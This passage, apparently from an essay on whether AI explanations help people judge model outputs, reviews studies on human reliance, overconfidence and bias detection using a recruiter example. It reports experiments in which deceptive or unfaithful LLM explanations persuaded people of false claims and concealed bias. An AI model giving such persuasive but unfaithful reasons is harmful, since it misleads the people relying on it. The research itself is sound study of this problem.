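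The right to contest can't fully replace an explanation in either case. The Court of Justice said in CK's case that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't contest it effectively. An applicant who has heard only about the budget will send the employer proof of budget experience. A human reviewer who reads the CV afresh could still correct the mistake, because the model's reason would no longer decide the outcome, but the same model would assess the next applicant with a career gap.

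## Do explanations lead people to trust the right outputs?

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes only if they notice them. Suppose the employer's recruiter sees the model's verdict on each CV with a written explanation, then makes the decision. The explanation improves her decisions if it makes her more likely to overrule the model when it is wrong than when it is right. Most experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept a model's answers but not much better at choosing which ones to accept.

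### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what people do with its outputs. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, complain that researchers often treat the two as the same. A recruiter who distrusts a model may still follow its recommendations because she is short of time. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts its outputs when they are right and rejects them when they are wrong.

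Here is an invented system that answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

| Condition | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Users' correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 13 | 79 |
| Users accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation raises correct decisions from 70 to 79, but it doesn't make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it raises acceptance of both by 15 percentage points. Users make more correct decisions only because the system is usually right, and they would make even more by accepting every answer. If the system got only 20 answers right, the same 15-point rise would cut correct decisions from 55 to 46.

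More accurate decisions aren't enough to show that explanations improved people's judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, raises this doubt about studies in which explanations appeared to help. It also cites many studies in which explanations led people to rely on AI less appropriately.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They asked 308 people in the United States eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional assistant called Theta helped, using text that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, which the participants didn't know. These are the shares of Theta's answers that they adopted as their own:

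| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Wrong answers did better than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When answers had no links, participants rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 out of 7 on average, and those for wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers without links.

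Links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources chatbots cite.

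Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how often the model is right. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table, links alone would lead to more correct decisions when the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, links with an explanation would do better, though people would also accept more wrong answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One, from Theta, put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still accepted 69.7% of them, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

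### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were correct. The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

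Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their score for spotting errors was 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to mean much. A recruiter therefore has reason to be wary of feeling reassured when a model explains a rejection in detail.

Steyvers and colleagues also simulated wording that matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. People's confidence then followed the model's accuracy more closely, but they didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They could better tell when the model was wrong, but usually lacked the expertise to find the right answer. A recruiter has some expertise, so "I am not sure" next to a verdict with a probability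 of 0.62 might prompt her to read that CV more carefully.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found overconfidence in a fact-checking experiment. People who saw retrieved evidence or a model's explanation were confident when they were right, but their average confidence was still above 0.6 out of 1 when they were wrong.

### Explanations for false claims

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues deliberately gave people misleading explanations. Each of 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation written by GPT-3, and could change their ratings.

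The system's wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with explanations. When the system labeled a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and an explanation added another 0.32. When it labeled a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible, as they are for the spread of false news. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often agreed with what people already thought. Someone who has rated a true headline 4.5 can move only half a point further towards the truth. The comparison with bare verdicts is therefore better evidence that explanations can mislead.

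An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on faulty logic. Deceptive explanations for false headlines persuaded people less when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons, but for true headlines this made no clear difference. (The researchers' own labels weren't perfect. In a separate set of trivia questions, they counted it as true that an aircraft's black box is black, and as deceptive the correct explanation that it is orange.)

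Checking the logic wouldn't help the recruiter with "no budget experience", which is a logical enough reason but had no effect on the model.

GPT-3 is old, but newer models seem to have the same problem. Herrewijnen et al. cite two 2026 studies (Palta et al.; Fan et al.) in which people often found models' self-explanations persuasive even when the models were wrong.

None of the experiments by Kim, Steyvers and Danry showed people the long chains of thought that recent models write. The closest evidence is a small study that Kim and colleagues ran first, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers, four of them because the responses went step by step. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. A chain of thought is long and step-by-step, so people could well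 trust it more than they should.

### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. *In Search of Verifiability* cites five studies in which people working with an AI system and its explanations did better than either the people or the system alone. The paper argues that an explanation's value depends on whether it lets someone verify the answer.

Verification helps most when it takes less work than finding the answer. Suppose a model claims that 8,633 isn't a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Anyone can check this with one multiplication, without searching for the factors. If the model claims that 8,637 is prime because it tried every possible divisor, the reader has to try them all again. (It isn't prime, since it is divisible by 3.)

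A recruiter can check the explanation "the job requires a forklift licence and the CV doesn't list one" in a few seconds. Checking "the applicant seems unreliable" might take several phone calls to former employers. The first explanation is more useful to the recruiter, even if the licence had no effect on the model's output.

Making people think first can also help. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices in which people had limited access to an AI system's recommendations, so they had to work more out for themselves. They relied on the system less when it was wrong, but found the task more demanding. In another experiment, people spotted logical flaws better when a system framed its information as questions than when a system that was always right gave them explanations. The recruiter could write down her own verdict before opening the model's, but with 300 applications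 this would take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

Expertise probably matters too. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may see through a technical explanation that convinces a layperson. Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online, so an experienced recruiter judging CVs might do better than they did.

### Can explanations help people notice discrimination?

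Schoeffer and colleagues gave 600 people recommendations from an AI system and asked them to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third on words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights came from two classifiers, both simple enough that the researchers treated the highlights as faithful.

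Both classifiers made the same 14 recommendations. Eight were right, and the six mistakes followed stereotypes, with three women professors labelled as teachers and three men teachers labelled as professors. Yet people rated the system's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average when they saw job-related words and 2.54 when they saw gendered ones.

People who rated the system least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who rated it most fair. According to Gallaga's university article about the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, highlighting gendered words made overrides 4.5 percentage points more likely than highlighting job-related ones. But people didn't become better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences weren't statistically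 significant.

The explanations did change who was affected by the mistakes. Without them, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights halved that gap to 9.7 points, partly because people mistook more men professors for teachers. Job-related highlights widened it. So an employer could make its recruiters' decisions less equal by showing them a faithful explanation with nothing objectionable in it.

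Discrimination is even harder to see when it works through a proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had people predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model trained to be biased against women. Some versions of the model used the applicant's gender, and others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants also saw how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction.

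These explanations helped people notice the bias when it came through gender, but not when it came through the university. In both cases they also made people more likely to agree with the model's biased predictions. This conflicts with the biography experiment, where gendered highlights led people to disagree more. One possible reason is that the loan application included gender among several other features, such as the applicant's occupation, while the gendered highlights came from a classifier that used only words that predict gender.

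In the university version, telling people that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women led them to notice the unfairness more often and make more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group. Facts about how the model treated many applicants helped more than an explanation of each prediction.

For an explanation to alert people to an unfair output, they have to consider the feature behind it unfair. In *Explaining Models* (2019), explanations of how a decision would change if one feature changed were the most effective at exposing that feature's unequal effects, but only for people who already objected to its use. A recruiter who thinks it reasonable to penalise career gaps will take the explanation "the career gap counted against this applicant" as a sign that the model works.

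### Complexity, hidden bias and withheld information

The recruiter can check a reason against the CV, but the model is too complex for her to check it against the computation, so she may trust a reason that fits the CV but isn't faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model and hide the ways it fails. The recruiter's trust would be warranted if an engineer had tested the model's explanations by editing CVs, but it would then rest on those tests rather than on her own reading.

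An acceptable reason is very weak evidence that a model is fair, because a model with hidden bias will usually give one too. Suppose one screening model in ten is biased. Fair models give an acceptable reason for 99% of their rejections, and biased models for 95%. After reading one acceptable reason, the recruiter should lower her estimate of the probability that the model is biased from 10% to about 9.6%. The experiments suggest she would feel much more reassured than that.

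When an employer or provider withholds part of an explanation, the recruiter has to trust their judgement about what to leave out. She can't tell whether a missing sentence protected the applicant's medical history or hid an embarrassing instruction to the model. But if she distrusts every incomplete answer, she may reject correct ones. In the experiment with Theta, 29 people reported rejecting answers because they came without sources, though a missing source doesn't make an answer wrong. She would have better reason to trust the explanation if an independent auditor had seen the full text and confirmed that the omissions were justified.

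### Can tested reliability replace an explanation?

Because explanations mislead people so easily, it may seem better to ignore them and judge the model by its record. People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and a plausible but false theory of the mechanism wouldn't have made it safer. Similarly, people have more reason to trust a model that has correctly read 9,990 of 10,000 invoices than one that writes a well-worded explanation for each.

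This argument is strong when someone can score the answers, the test cases resemble the new ones and the model hasn't changed since the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues mostly want people to make the decisions, but they accept that a model could reason and decide by itself when little is at stake. For autonomous systems in high-stakes work, they think self-explanations aren't enough without continued monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

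Hiring does not meet these conditions well, because nobody has a list of correct hiring decisions. If the employer scores the model against its recruiters' past decisions, a model that copies their prejudices will score well. If the employer uses job performance instead, it has no data on the people it rejected.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most to a particular person. Suppose the model is right on 950 of 1,000 test applications, but on only 30 of the 50 from people with career gaps. Its accuracy is then 60% for applicants with gaps and about 97% for everyone else. An applicant with a gap who hears that the model is 95% accurate would be badly misled. The employer could publish separate figures for each group, but only for groups it had thought to test.

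Even a model that was 95% accurate for every group would wrongly reject some people, and they would need to know what to dispute. Perhaps the applicant spent the eighteen-month gap running a warehouse abroad, and the model misread the heading she listed that job under. She can correct the mistake in one email if the employer tells her that the gap counted against her, but not if it tells her only that the model is usually right.

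The applicant may also object to a rejection that was accurate by the employer's standards. Suppose parents of young children did leave the job sooner on average. A model that penalised parenthood might then predict well, and more testing would confirm this. The applicant could still object that the employer shouldn't reject people for being parents, but only if she knew that this was the reason.

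Defenders of testing can reply that a false reason, like the budget explanation, leaves her worse off than no reason. They would offer her the test results and a new review by a person who hasn't seen the model's decision, which would be fairer than an untested explanation. But the new reviewer might also misread the CV or object to hiring parents, and she would need to know the reviewer's reason to contest that decision too.

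The strength of a person's claim to an explanation depends largely on who suffers from a mistake. Someone who uses a model to translate a menu can reasonably rely on its track record, since she chose the tool and will be the one who gets the wrong dish if it fails. The applicant didn't choose the screening model, and the employer loses little by wrongly rejecting her when it has hundreds of other candidates. She therefore has a much stronger claim to a reason, and to one that somebody has tested.
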